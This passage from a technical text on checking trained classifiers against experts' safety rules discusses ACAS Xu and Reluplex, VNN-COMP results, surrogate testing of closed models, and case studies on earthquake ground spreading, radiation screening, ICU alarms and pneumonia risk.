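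Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no such number can rule out faulty advice in a network with continuous inputs, and checked ten rules with a solver instead. One premise, in the units of the system, is a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet (17 km), an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60. The conclusion is that "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500. To check that a network never advises "clear of conflict", the solver looks for an input where that score is no higher than any of the other four. These are seven of the ten rules:

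| If | Then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder is distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 |
| The same, roughly | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| The intruder is directly ahead (two rules) | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| The intruder is near and approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network |
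| Vertical separation is large | Never advise a strong turn | Undecided for 1 network |
| Vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 network |

The last violation matched a discrepancy with the lookup table also seen in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

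Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It gives each neuron one variable for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and temporarily allows pairs of values that violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has corrected the same neuron five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others. Reluplex solved each of eight simple queries about these networks in at most 93 seconds. With four hours per query, the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, and the best of the other general-purpose solvers solved three.

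The rules themselves took longer to check, with the 41 proofs in the first row averaging about 2.7 hours each. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, and its creators acknowledge that its proofs are therefore not fully guaranteed.

The ACAS Xu rules are still a good model for writing domain safety rules for a network. Most of them cover a whole region of situations, not just those close to a recorded case, and every condition is in a unit that a pilot or engineer can check.

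### What current verifiers can do

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,373 queries in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 queries (94%), proving that the property held in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. It also won in 2025, when eight teams entered (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck came second in 2026, settling 3,108 queries. Its team at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months.

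A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of which half of the job is hard. It tries gradient descent, then linear bounds, and never splits. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27%. (SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting does not explain the whole gap.)

Many of the queries behind the 94% ask whether small disturbances of one recorded input, often an image, can change the class, so the figure is not a developer's chance of success with a domain safety rule. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some queries about it let only a single pixel vary. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and their rules are still in the competition as 186 queries, now with a limit of 116 seconds each. Rules that compare two inputs are newer. The 2026 edition added 50 monotonicity queries on the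 ACAS Xu networks to its second track, in which only six tools scored.

Verifiers also make mistakes. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum gave 58. These counts may be too low, because the true answer is usually unknown. The judges can reject a false "satisfied" only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so an error that all the tools share goes unnoticed. Some test sets therefore contain planted counterexamples that are hard to find. Requiring every tool to produce a proof of each pass would help more, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

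The judges have also changed how they treat rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples slightly outside the input domain, so one tool could prove a rule while another found a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the domain. If its output misses the required limit by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a pass.

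### Rules about things that are not inputs

So far, every premise has been a condition on the classifier's inputs, such as odour, groundwater depth or the distance to another aircraft. For a network that processes images from a car's camera, the expert's rule might be "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake". The network's inputs are pixel brightness values, and nobody can write "a pedestrian is ahead" as a condition on them. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change while the premise stays true. A formula that separated all images with pedestrians from all images without them would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train a network for that task.

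Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting statements about the world with statements about a network's inputs the embedding gap. They divide the work into three proofs, and their example of a car in a crosswind shows how these fit together:

1. Any controller that obeys the steering rule keeps the car on the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.
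2. If the network obeys the rescaled rule, the controller obeys the rule in metres.
3. This particular network obeys the rescaled rule.

The rule's limit of 3.25 metres is half the width of the 6-metre road plus 0.25 metres for sensor error. A proof assistant (a program that checks a human's proof line by line) handles the first step, and a neural-network solver handles the third. The second step is easy here because the rescaling is an invertible formula. For a camera, the second step would need a formula for how a street becomes an image, including the effects of the light, the lens and the pedestrian's clothing.

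There are several ways to bridge the gap, each of which adds an assumption.

A rule's premise can refer to a labelled photograph, as in "the image differs from this photograph of a pedestrian by at most a small amount in each pixel". It is usually safe to assume that the label is right and that the change is too small to remove the pedestrian. But the rule then covers only images close to the photographs in the collection, so it misses every pedestrian who looks different from the ones photographed.

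One method puts an image generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image, in front of the network being checked. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The solver treats the two as one network with five inputs, so the rule can be about distance. Another benchmark does the same for an aircraft on a taxiway, using its sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the environment. This method assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera might record, and that each image shows what its inputs specify. Four numbers can't describe every street, and if no setting produces a pedestrian in snow, the proof does not cover that case.

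The MetaRoom benchmark uses three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see as it moves, and gives the solver the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These ranges also contain images that no camera position produces, which can cause false alarms. A pass is valid only if the scan is accurate and nothing in the room has moved. The permitted camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

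**A box around example sentences can stand in for their meaning.** Rules for chatbots have the same gap, because a condition such as "the user asks whether this is a robot" is about meaning rather than letters. The safeNLP benchmark generates variants of a sentence with the same meaning, then converts the sentence and its variants into lists of 30 numbers. The rule's premise is the smallest box that contains these lists. This assumes that every sentence with that meaning falls inside one of the boxes built this way, but a new paraphrase may fall outside them all. If a box also contains sentences with another meaning, the rule requires the wrong answer for them.

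**A second network can define the concept.** The premise then becomes "the detector reports a pedestrian". The 2026 version of VNN-LIB allows a query to contain more than one network, so a developer can at least write such a rule. But if neither network recognises a pedestrian at night, the premise is false and the rule counts as satisfied. The check therefore relies on the detector working where the classifier fails, which is doubtful if both were trained on the same photographs.

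**One option is to check a later part of the system.** ACAS Xu receives distances and speeds, not images, so its rules can refer directly to its inputs. This assumes that the sensors measure these quantities accurately enough. Where a system has such a part, this is probably the best option, because engineers can test the sensors separately and include their error in the rule, as in the crosswind example. It doesn't work for a network that goes directly from pixels to brakes.

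### Models open only to queries

A developer who buys a classifier as an online service can send it inputs and read the answers, but has no trees or weights to translate. Random queries are a poor way to look for violations. With nine odours and nine spore colours, only one random mushroom in 81 meets the premise of the green-print rule, so about 12 in 1,000 queries test it.

MLCheck, the tool whose rule notation appeared earlier, uses the queries to build a model that a solver can read. Sharma and colleagues call the method property-driven testing. It works in a loop:

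1. Send randomly chosen inputs to the real model and record its answers.
2. Train a surrogate model on these answers, either a decision tree or a small neural network.
3. Translate the surrogate and the negated rule into a formula, and let Z3 search for counterexamples. After each one, add a condition that excludes it, so that the solver has to find another.
4. Try every counterexample on the real model. If the real model breaks the rule too, keep the input as a proven violation.
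5. If it doesn't, add the input and the real answer to the surrogate's training data, train the surrogate again and return to step 3.

Each false alarm improves the surrogate in the region that matters for the rule. The loop ends after a number of samples set by the user.

This can beat random testing. Suppose the hidden model labels every mushroom with a purple cap from waste ground edible. There are ten cap colours and seven habitats. To show the violation directly, an input must have the right cap colour, habitat, odour and spore print. Only one random input in 5,670 does, so 1,000 random queries have a 16% chance of including one. But about 14 of the 1,000 will be purple-capped mushrooms from waste ground, with various odours and spore prints, and that may be enough for the surrogate to learn the pattern. The solver then combines the pattern with the rule's premise and proposes an odourless,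 green-spored, purple-capped mushroom from waste ground, and one more query confirms the violation.

The method depends on the hidden model's error being part of a wider pattern. If the model is wrong only when all four attributes match, the first 1,000 queries will probably not trigger the error, so the surrogate cannot learn it.

If a counterexample found on the surrogate also breaks the rule when run on the original model, the violation is real, however inaccurate the surrogate is. A proof that the surrogate obeys the rule does not establish that the original model obeys it.

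### How a forest broke a doctor's rule

A surrogate also helps when the developer has the whole model but it is too big to check exactly. Wang and colleagues first tried to go through every combination of branches in a random forest, but they managed this only when the number of trees and their depth added up to no more than 15, and they called such forests toys. They then built TEPV, a tool that searches for violations instead of trying to prove that a rule holds.

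They tested it on a forest of 100 trees, with no limit on depth, that predicts diabetes. The forest was trained on data from 668 patients, with another 100 patients as a test set. The doctor's rule, described earlier, requires a positive diagnosis for patients who fall within certain limits on seven attributes.

TEPV first extracts simple if-then rules from the forest, such as "if the patient is 27.5 or younger, vote negative with weight 113". To classify a patient, it adds up the weights of the rules whose conditions she meets. An optimiser adjusts the extraction so that the rules agree with the forest on as many test cases as possible. For the diabetes forest, 24 rules remained.

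Next, TEPV discards the extracted rules that can't apply to anyone who meets the doctor's premise. Among the rest, it looks for a group that one patient could satisfy together and whose combined vote is negative. Such a group breaks the doctor's rule in the surrogate, and its conditions mark out a smaller region to search:

| Attribute | Doctor's premise | Narrowed region |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 7.51 to 10.65 | 7.51 to 9.5 |
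| Plasma glucose | above 138.52 | above 157.5 |
| Body mass index | 26.94 to 60.39 | 27.9 to 28.9 |
| Family-history score | 0.63 to 2.23 | 0.63 to 1.1 |
| Age | any | up to 27.5 |

The limits on blood pressure, insulin and skinfold thickness stay the same. The new limits on pregnancies, body mass index and family history are enough by themselves to reduce the region to about 0.6% of its former size.

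Finally, a generative network trained on the patient records produces artificial patients. A filter keeps only those that fall in the narrowed region, and TEPV runs the real forest on them. One of these patients was the 21-year-old with eight pregnancies whom the forest labelled negative, so the forest breaks the doctor's rule.

The published weights also suggest why. She satisfies seven extracted rules that vote positive, mostly because of her high glucose and her pregnancies, with a total weight of 295. She also satisfies three rules that vote negative, two for a body mass index below certain limits and one for her age, with a total weight of 351. Without the age rule, the negative total would be 238 and the surrogate would classify her as diabetic. Age is the only attribute that the doctor's rule leaves out. The weights describe the surrogate, so they give the doctor only a clue about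 the forest.

The generative network's artificial patients resemble the records, so few of them will pass the filter where records are scarce. A developer who cares more about finding violations than about whether they are realistic could instead draw inputs evenly from the narrowed region.

### What a search without a result cannot show

Tests like these can show that a model obeys a rule only if they cover every permitted input. Whatever queries a model has answered correctly, another model could give the same answers and still break the rule on an untested input that meets the premise. Trying all 17 trillion combinations that the green-print rule covers would take 197 days at a million queries a second, or more than 5,000 years through an online service that answers 100 a second.

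Some tools report a pass anyway. SobolBox, which came twelfth in the 2026 competition, treats a network as a closed box. It spreads test points evenly over the input domain, searches around the highest and lowest outputs, and reports "satisfied" if none of the tested outputs comes near a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The judges counted 204 of them as correct, and two of the tool's results as wrong. That is a good record, but a developer using the tool can't be sure the next verdict will be correct.

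A search that finds no violation also does not establish an upper limit on how often the model fails. The upper bound calculated earlier for a run of correct answers assumes that the cases are a random sample of the inputs that meet the premise. MLCheck and TEPV choose inputs where the surrogate is wrong, so the bound does not apply even if 10,000 of them produce no violation. For a closed model, it therefore makes sense to run both a targeted search, which is more likely to find a violation, and a separate random sample, which limits the error rate if the search finds nothing. Both results apply only to the version of the model that answered the queries, and a provider can replace that version without notice.

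## What have such checks found in trained classifiers?

Kumar's study of lateral spreading, a preprint from March 2026, describes in unusual detail how trained models fare against expert rules. The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. A site counts as spreading if remote sensing showed that the ground had moved more than 0.3 metres, and 42% of the sites met this threshold. Kumar used 5,832 sites for training and 1,459 for testing. The models use only four attributes of each site: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open face, slope and peak shaking.

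He checked the four rules introduced earlier. The groundwater rule forbids a prediction of spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. The distance rule forbids one more than 2.5 km from an open face when shaking is below 0.35 g. The flat-ground rule has the same distance and shaking conditions but applies only to slopes below 0.1%. The shaking rule requires that stronger shaking never lower the score.

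The rules are based on soil research, but Kumar set the limits himself and chose the four rules to try out different kinds of formula. He considers the method, rather than the rules, to be his contribution.

### An accurate model that broke every rule

Kumar's main model, the XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees, classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly and broke all four rules. These are three of the counterexamples:

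| Rule | Groundwater (m) | Distance (km) | Slope (%) | Shaking (g) | Score | Probability of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater | 5.001 | 1.35 | 1.58 | 0.37 | +0.065 | 52% |
| Distance | 1.73 | 2.501 | 0.05 | 0.33 | +0.169 | 54% |
| Flat ground | 1.72 | 2.501 | 0.05 | 0.33 | +0.169 | 54% |

The counterexample to the shaking rule is a pair of sites that differ only in shaking. The site with shaking of 0.52 g scores 0.15 lower than the site with 0.42 g.

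The model breaks all four rules, but that count slightly overstates its faults, because two of the failures come from a single error in one corner of the input domain. The counterexamples to the distance and flat-ground rules are practically the same site, and because its slope is only 0.05%, either counterexample breaks both rules.

The groundwater violation is more serious. Kumar repeated that check with seven limits, every half metre from 3 to 6 metres, and the model broke the rule each time. He concludes that the violation is a persistent pattern and not a narrow edge case. But the seven results are not independent. A site with groundwater deeper than 6 metres also exceeds the six lower limits, so the counterexample at 6 metres (score +0.045) is enough to break the rule at all seven. The result at 5.5 metres is more informative, because the solver found a site with a score of +1.405,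 or a probability of 80%. This is a high-confidence error well inside the premise, whereas the model's violations of the distance rule lie just past the limit.

### Why 1.6 billion grid points missed a violation

Kumar also looked for violations of the distance rule without a solver, by running the model on a regular grid of sites. His finest grid had 200 evenly spaced values of each attribute, or 200⁴ = 1.6 billion sites. Running the model on all of them took 184 seconds and found no violation, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds.

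The grid misses the violations because its values are too far apart. The violations occur only between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the open face. With 200 values between 0 and 3.29 km, neighbouring distances are 3.29/199 ≈ 0.0165 km apart, more than three times the width of that range. The grid has consecutive values at 2.496 km and 2.513 km, on either side of the violations. Kumar's coarser grids, with 30, 50, 100 and 150 values per attribute, miss them too.

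A grid fine enough to be sure of landing in the sliver would need 659 values per attribute, or about 189 billion sites in total. Checking them all at the same speed would take six hours. A tester would also have to know the sliver's width in advance to choose this spacing.

The comparison is a little unfair to testing, however. The finest grid had 32.64 million points inside the premise of the distance rule, but they shared only 48 distances, none of which was in the sliver. If the same number of points had been scattered at random within the premise, nearly all would have had different distances. The sliver takes up at most 0.003% of the premise, so at most about 980 points would have landed in it. The number that hit violations could be smaller, because the violations may not occur at every groundwater depth and level of shaking. But even if they covered only 1% of those combinations, about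 10 points would have hit them.

A tester who tried sites just beyond each limit of the rule, as software testers often do, might have needed far fewer. Kumar's result is therefore a good argument against regular grids but a weaker one against testing in general.

### What retraining fixed, and what it cost

Kumar then retrained XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine, the additive model described earlier, with monotone constraints. These constraints force the score to move in only one direction as an attribute increases.

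| Model | Test accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | 82.5% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| XGBoost, constraints on groundwater, distance and shaking | 69.3% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| Additive model, no constraints | 80.1% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Additive model, constraint on shaking | 70.5% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
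| Additive model, constraints on all four attributes | 67.2% | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved |

No model passed the groundwater rule, which concerns the level of the score. The monotone constraint on the XGBoost model ensures that deeper groundwater never raises the score, but does not ensure that it lowers the score enough to satisfy the rule. The solver found a site that still scores +0.221 with groundwater at 5.014 metres and the weakest permitted shaking, 0.33 g. The site is only 11 metres from an open face, which outweighs the effect of the deep groundwater.

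The unconstrained additive model failed in a different place from XGBoost. Its counterexample to the flat-ground rule is 2.72 km from the open face, past the 2.5 km limit, with a score of only +0.03. It broke the groundwater rule by a much wider margin, scoring +1.68 (84%) for a site 5 metres from the open face.

The loss of accuracy is too large to be chance, since the sampling error on 1,459 test sites is about 2 points either way. In the additive model, constraining shaking alone lowered accuracy by 9.6 points and made the model satisfy one rule. Constraining the other three attributes as well lowered accuracy by another 3.3 points and made the model satisfy two more rules.

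A model that always predicts "no spreading" obeys all four rules and is right about 58% of the time, because 58% of the sites did not spread. The unconstrained additive model is 22 percentage points more accurate than this baseline, and the fully constrained one is only 9 points more accurate, so by this measure the constraints removed more than half of what the model had learned from the data.

The worst violation may be considerably larger than the last remaining one, which Kumar describes as thin. That violation is the site mentioned earlier with a score of +0.012, and it has a slope of only 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. If all four constraints work as intended, a steeper site with stronger shaking must score at least as high.

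A fully monotone model is very easy to check. Its highest score within the premise must be in one corner, where the groundwater is just over 5 metres deep, the distance is zero, and the slope and shaking are at their maximum. Running the model once on that site, without a solver, would show whether the rule holds and how bad any violation is.

Kumar trained 33 variants with different depths, numbers of trees and numbers of pairwise terms to see whether better settings could avoid the loss of accuracy. The unconstrained variants were 74.0% to 84.2% accurate and the constrained ones 67.2% to 70.5%. No variant was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant. Compliance here refers only to the shaking rule, and Kumar measured it on 120 sampled series of sites in which only the shaking changes. He used the solver only on the five models in the table.

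### An explanation that looked reasonable

Developers often inspect a model with a feature attribution method, which estimates how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. Kumar applied a popular one, SHAP, to the site where XGBoost breaks the groundwater rule with a score of +2.31. SHAP divides the difference between this score and the model's average score among the four attributes:

| Attribute | Value | Contribution to the score |
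|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

SHAP ranks groundwater last. An engineer reading this table would see an open face fairly close by, strong shaking and a steep slope, and might well find the prediction sensible.

The attribution correctly shows that groundwater had little influence on the score. That small influence is the classifier's fault, because the rule requires deep groundwater to override everything else. With the other contributions unchanged, groundwater would have had to contribute −2.43 or less to override them. SHAP has no information about the rule, so it can't flag the small contribution as a problem. An engineer who had the rule in mind could spot it, but comparing the depth with the predicted class would be quicker.

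Attribution was more useful for the shaking rule. When Kumar plotted the contribution of shaking for all the test sites together, it dropped sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g instead of rising. An earlier study he co-wrote had found the problem this way. The plot shows that something is wrong in that range, but a plot without such a drop would not prove that the model obeys the rule everywhere.

### How far the Christchurch results reach

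The study covers one earthquake and has a single author. Its models use four attributes, which makes them easy for a solver to check. Only 4 training sites met the premise of the distance rule. None of them spread, which agrees with the rule but is very little evidence. Kumar warns that the limits apply to Christchurch and that engineers elsewhere would have to set their own. He has published his code and models, so others can repeat the checks.

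Kumar claims to be the first to verify domain-specific rules, but he overlooks both the recalled-car check in Silas and Gisolfi's (2022) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*. Gisolfi checked tree ensembles against rules for hospital patients, aircraft and vehicles carrying radioactive material. Kumar's narrower claim, to be the first to do this in geotechnical engineering, may still be right.

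### Radiation screening at ports of entry

Gisolfi's tool, the Tree Ensemble Accreditor (TEA), handles forests in which each tree casts one vote. It translates the forest into a formula with only true-or-false variables, so it can use a solver for pure logic, which is often faster than an SMT solver.

One of the forests he checked screens vehicles for dangerous radioactive material at US ports of entry. Sensors scan each passing vehicle, and the model either clears it or flags it for manual inspection. Many harmless loads are slightly radioactive, so inspecting every vehicle that triggers a sensor wastes a lot of time.

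The nuclear physicists who worked on the system had long wanted to know whether the type of vehicle could change its answer from "dangerous" to "safe". A dangerous source should set off the alarm whether it travels in a truck or a van. Otherwise, a smuggler might avoid detection by choosing the right vehicle.

Gisolfi checked six candidate models on more than 100,000 test cases, each with over 300 attributes. For each case, TEA searched for a way to change the prediction by shifting about ten of the vehicle's attributes by up to three standard deviations, with everything else held fixed. This check was stricter than the physicists' rule because it also counted a change from "safe" to "dangerous" as a failure. The roughly 600,000 checks took less than 90 minutes on many processors.

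| Model | Test accuracy | Cases where the vehicle could not change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | 98.693% | 99.983% |
| M1 | 98.655% | 100% |
| M2 | 98.675% | 99.998% |
| M3 | 98.628% | 100% |
| M4 | 98.615% | 99.956% |
| M5 | 98.598% | 100% |

The physicists trained the odd-numbered models with one set-up and the even-numbered models with another. All three odd-numbered models passed on every case, while all three even-numbered ones failed on some. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen M0, the most accurate model, which fails on about 17 cases in 100,000. Choosing M1 instead would have lowered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points, whereas in Christchurch compliance lowered it by 10 points or more.

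In one counterexample, the model classified a dangerous load as safe when the values for vehicle size and payload size were low. The error occurred only when the vehicle size was between 0 and 5.6, although the search could move that value by up to 432 in either direction. Random variations of the same case would seldom have fallen in such a narrow range.

TEA searched only around the recorded test cases, so a pass in this table is not a proof over the whole input domain. Even M1 might fail on a load unlike any of those cases. Nobody outside the project can repeat the check, because Gisolfi had to withhold the names of the models and attributes for security reasons.

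The result also shows why it helps to ask a specific question. When Gisolfi let all the attributes vary by just 0.01 standard deviations, only 22% of the cases were certain to keep their prediction. That figure gives the physicists little idea of what to fix.

### Alarms in critical care

The thesis also contains a medical case. Monitors in intensive care sound alarms constantly, and staff must decide whether a nurse can deal with an alarm or a doctor has to come. Gisolfi trained two forests to make this decision, each with 10 trees of depth up to 10. Both were trained on the same 837 records of vital signs from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, but a doctor labelled the records for one forest and a nurse for the other. In the group's experience, medical experts disagree on about 30% of such cases.

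He checked six rules, all requiring the forest to call the event severe. He presents them as examples of what clinicians might demand, without attributing them to any particular clinician, so they are best regarded as demonstrations, although the data are real.

Both forests broke all six rules over the whole input domain. Some of these violations may involve impossible patients, because the search did not exclude, for instance, a diastolic blood pressure higher than the systolic one. Gisolfi therefore restricted the search to small boxes around the training records, extending 0.08 standard deviations in each direction.

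He also varied the alarm threshold. Each leaf of a tree stores the share of its training cases that were severe, and the tree votes "severe" if this share reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more alarms, so each rule has a highest threshold at which the forest still satisfies it. If that threshold is 0, the forest satisfies the rule only by classifying every event as severe.

| If the patient has | Highest safe threshold, doctor's labels | Highest safe threshold, nurse's labels |
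|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen of 75% or less | 0 | 0.27 |
| A heart rate of 20 or less | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| A heart rate above 130 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| A breathing rate above 30 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Blood oxygen of 85% or less and a breathing rate above 30 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Blood pressure above 150 over 100 | 0 | 0 |

(The thesis prints the third condition once as "130 or less", but the text and the plots have "above 130".)

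With the usual threshold of 0.5, the forest trained on the nurse's labels satisfies three of the six rules, and the one trained on the doctor's labels satisfies one. When the boxes are widened to 0.25 standard deviations, the nurse's forest satisfies only two. The doctor's forest can therefore classify a patient with a blood oxygen level of 75% as a mild case, even close to its training data. Gisolfi suggests that such failures can arise when a branch of a tree never tests the attribute in the rule, because even an extreme value then has no effect on that tree's vote.

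The one rule that both forests obey easily, about heart rates of 20 or less, may hold only vacuously. In Gisolfi's plot, the narrower search region appears to start above 25 beats per minute. If it does, the rule applies to no patient in that region.

### Collision avoidance and collision detection

For aircraft, Gisolfi reused eight of the ten ACAS Xu rules that Katz and colleagues had checked on neural networks. The official ACAS Xu lookup table is not public, so he generated a similar one with published code. He trained a decision tree and a set of neural networks to imitate it, then ran TEA on the tree and Reluplex on the networks.

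The tree reproduced its training data from the table perfectly but violated five of the eight rules. It satisfied the two about an intruder directly ahead and the one that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. The networks matched 99.67% of the data. They satisfied one rule and violated five, and Reluplex could not determine within 12 hours whether they satisfied the other two. TEA took between 4 seconds and 5 minutes per rule.

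A tree that matches every training example can still break a rule, either because the table itself contains advice that breaks the rule or because the tree gives bad advice in situations that fall between the table's entries. The check results apply only to Gisolfi's substitute table, so they are not evidence about the real system.

The collision studies by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use models that predict whether two simulated road vehicles on curved paths will collide. The six attributes describe the distance between the vehicles, the speed and starting direction of one of them, and how fast each is turning. The simulator supplied 30,000 training cases and 3,000 test cases. VoRF and later VoTE checked whether the model gives the right answer for each test case and for every input within 0.05 of it on each attribute. Most attributes run from 0 to 1. The studies do not involve an expert's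 rule.

| Model, as checked with VoTE | Test accuracy | Test cases with no error nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 20 trees, depth 10 | 90.4% | 48.9% |
| Random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% |
| Gradient boosting, 20 trees, depth 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% |
| Gradient boosting, 25 trees, depth 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% |

Deeper trees made the models more accurate but less stable. The largest forest classified 94.5% of the cases correctly, but it classified both the case and all the inputs near it correctly only 29.6% of the time. Gisolfi trained his own forests on data from the same simulator, checked them with a different method, and got a similar figure of 31.3% for that size.

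Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspected that the trees followed the clean training data too closely, so they added 750,000 slightly altered copies of the training cases. This raised the share of stable cases from 48.9% to 59.4% for the smaller forest in the table but lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. For the larger boosted model, the share of stable cases fell from 33.8% to 32.5%.

It is hard to say how dangerous the unstable cases are. Moving a vehicle by 5% of the range can turn a near miss into a collision, in which case the prediction should change. The simulated data leave out near misses in which the vehicles' safety margins overlap but the vehicles do not touch, so there is some gap between the two classes, but it is unclear whether the gap is wide enough to justify the requirement. A rule that covers a specific situation, such as two fast vehicles a few metres apart, would avoid this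 difficulty. Both tools let users program such rules, but neither paper reports results for any.

### The recalled cars

Bride and colleagues made up the recall behind the recalled-car rule in Silas. The auction records are real, but the paper identifies the faulty cars only by the placeholders B, C and YY.

Bride and colleagues trained forests of many sizes on these records and measured how long each check took. They say that passes and failures took almost the same time, so both occurred, but they don't report how many forests failed. A count would have been hard to interpret, because some failures could be false alarms. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary forest would recommend a recalled car.

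## When a model and a rule disagree, which one is wrong?

A counterexample proves that a model and a rule disagree on at least one input, but not whether the model or the rule is wrong. The model may have learned a false pattern, the data may be biased or mislabelled, the rule may be too broad, or the attributes may leave out something that the expert who wrote the rule had in mind. The right response depends on the cause. Forcing the model to follow the rule makes sense if the model has learned a false pattern, but would make a good model worse if the rule is too broad.

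### Tests for the four explanations

If the training records agree with the rule and only the model disagrees, the model has probably learned a false pattern. The developer can check this by looking up the labels of the records that meet the rule's premise. Kumar separates violations in regions without records from violations in regions where every record contradicts the model. He puts the violation of the flat-ground rule in the second group, though only one training record meets that rule's premise.

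Another test is to retrain the model several times on different parts of the data. If the counterexample often disappears, the model's answer was largely due to chance. Caruana, Lou and colleagues suggest this test in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) for a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. The model's predicted risk jumps at age 86 for no obvious reason and falls after 100. The fall would break a rule that risk never decreases with age. Few of the patients were over 95, so the researchers suspect that the fall is not real, but they also say it could be, because people who live past 100 may be unusually robust.

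If the pattern survives retraining and the records support it, the next step is to check the data by tracing some records back to their source, such as the patients' charts, to find out how each value and label came about. The pneumonia model, for instance, predicts a low risk for a breathing rate of 0 because the data use 0 when the rate is missing. If a rule required the high-risk class for any rate below 8, a solver would report a violation at 0, although the model and the expert are both right. The rule should apply only to rates above 0. The heart rate is 0 for 91% of the patients, and there are no values between 40 and 120, apparently because the people who compiled the data coded every rate in that range as normal.

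Experts make mistakes too. For *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), researchers derived 126 rules for predicting hospital deaths from intensive-care records and asked 15 clinicians to judge the risk of the patients each rule describes. The clinicians agreed with the data in most cases but overestimated some risks and underestimated others. The rules with the most disagreement also exposed two faults in the data, a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder (an unrecognised influence that distorts the link between an attribute and the outcome). A large disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the experts or the data are wrong.

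To test whether a rule is too broad, the developer can show the expert a counterexample without revealing the rule or the model's answer, and ask which class it belongs to. If the expert picks the same class as the model, the rule needs an exception. A confirmed real case can also refute a rule, as one edible mushroom with a green spore print would refute the rule that every green print means poison. A single case can't refute a rule about risk, because a high-risk patient may survive.

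Sometimes the expert says the answer depends on something that is not among the attributes. Kumar's models, for example, have no attribute for soil type, which an engineer would want to know. He mentions other work that added soil measurements to the Christchurch data. If two cases have the same attribute values but the expert puts them in different classes, no model that uses only those attributes can be right about both. The developer then has to add the missing attribute or require the safer class for both cases.

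### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. Another method learned rules that people could read, including the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

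Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients because, as Caruana and colleagues explain, those with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. But a doctor who used this pattern to decide whom to send home would endanger patients with asthma, who are at much higher risk without hospital treatment.

About 11% of the patients in the data died. Suppose that among patients with asthma, nearly all of whom received intensive care, 5% died, but 25% would have died if they had stayed at home. A model trained on the records learns to predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma. If a hospital relies on that prediction and sends 1,000 such patients home, 250 of them die instead of 50.

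The medical rule compares two patients, x and x′, who differ only in that x′ has asthma and x does not:

∀x, x′ ∈ X: (x and x′ differ only in asthma ∧ asthma(x) = no ∧ asthma(x′) = yes) → s(x) ≤ s(x′)

At least three kinds of model learned the opposite: the readable rules, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted attributes) and, two decades later, an additive model (a type Kumar also tested) built from data on 14,199 patients. Retraining would therefore not have removed the violation. Checking the labels would not have revealed an error either, since these patients did survive. The labels record what happened to patients under the care they received, but the doctor needs to know what would happen without that care.

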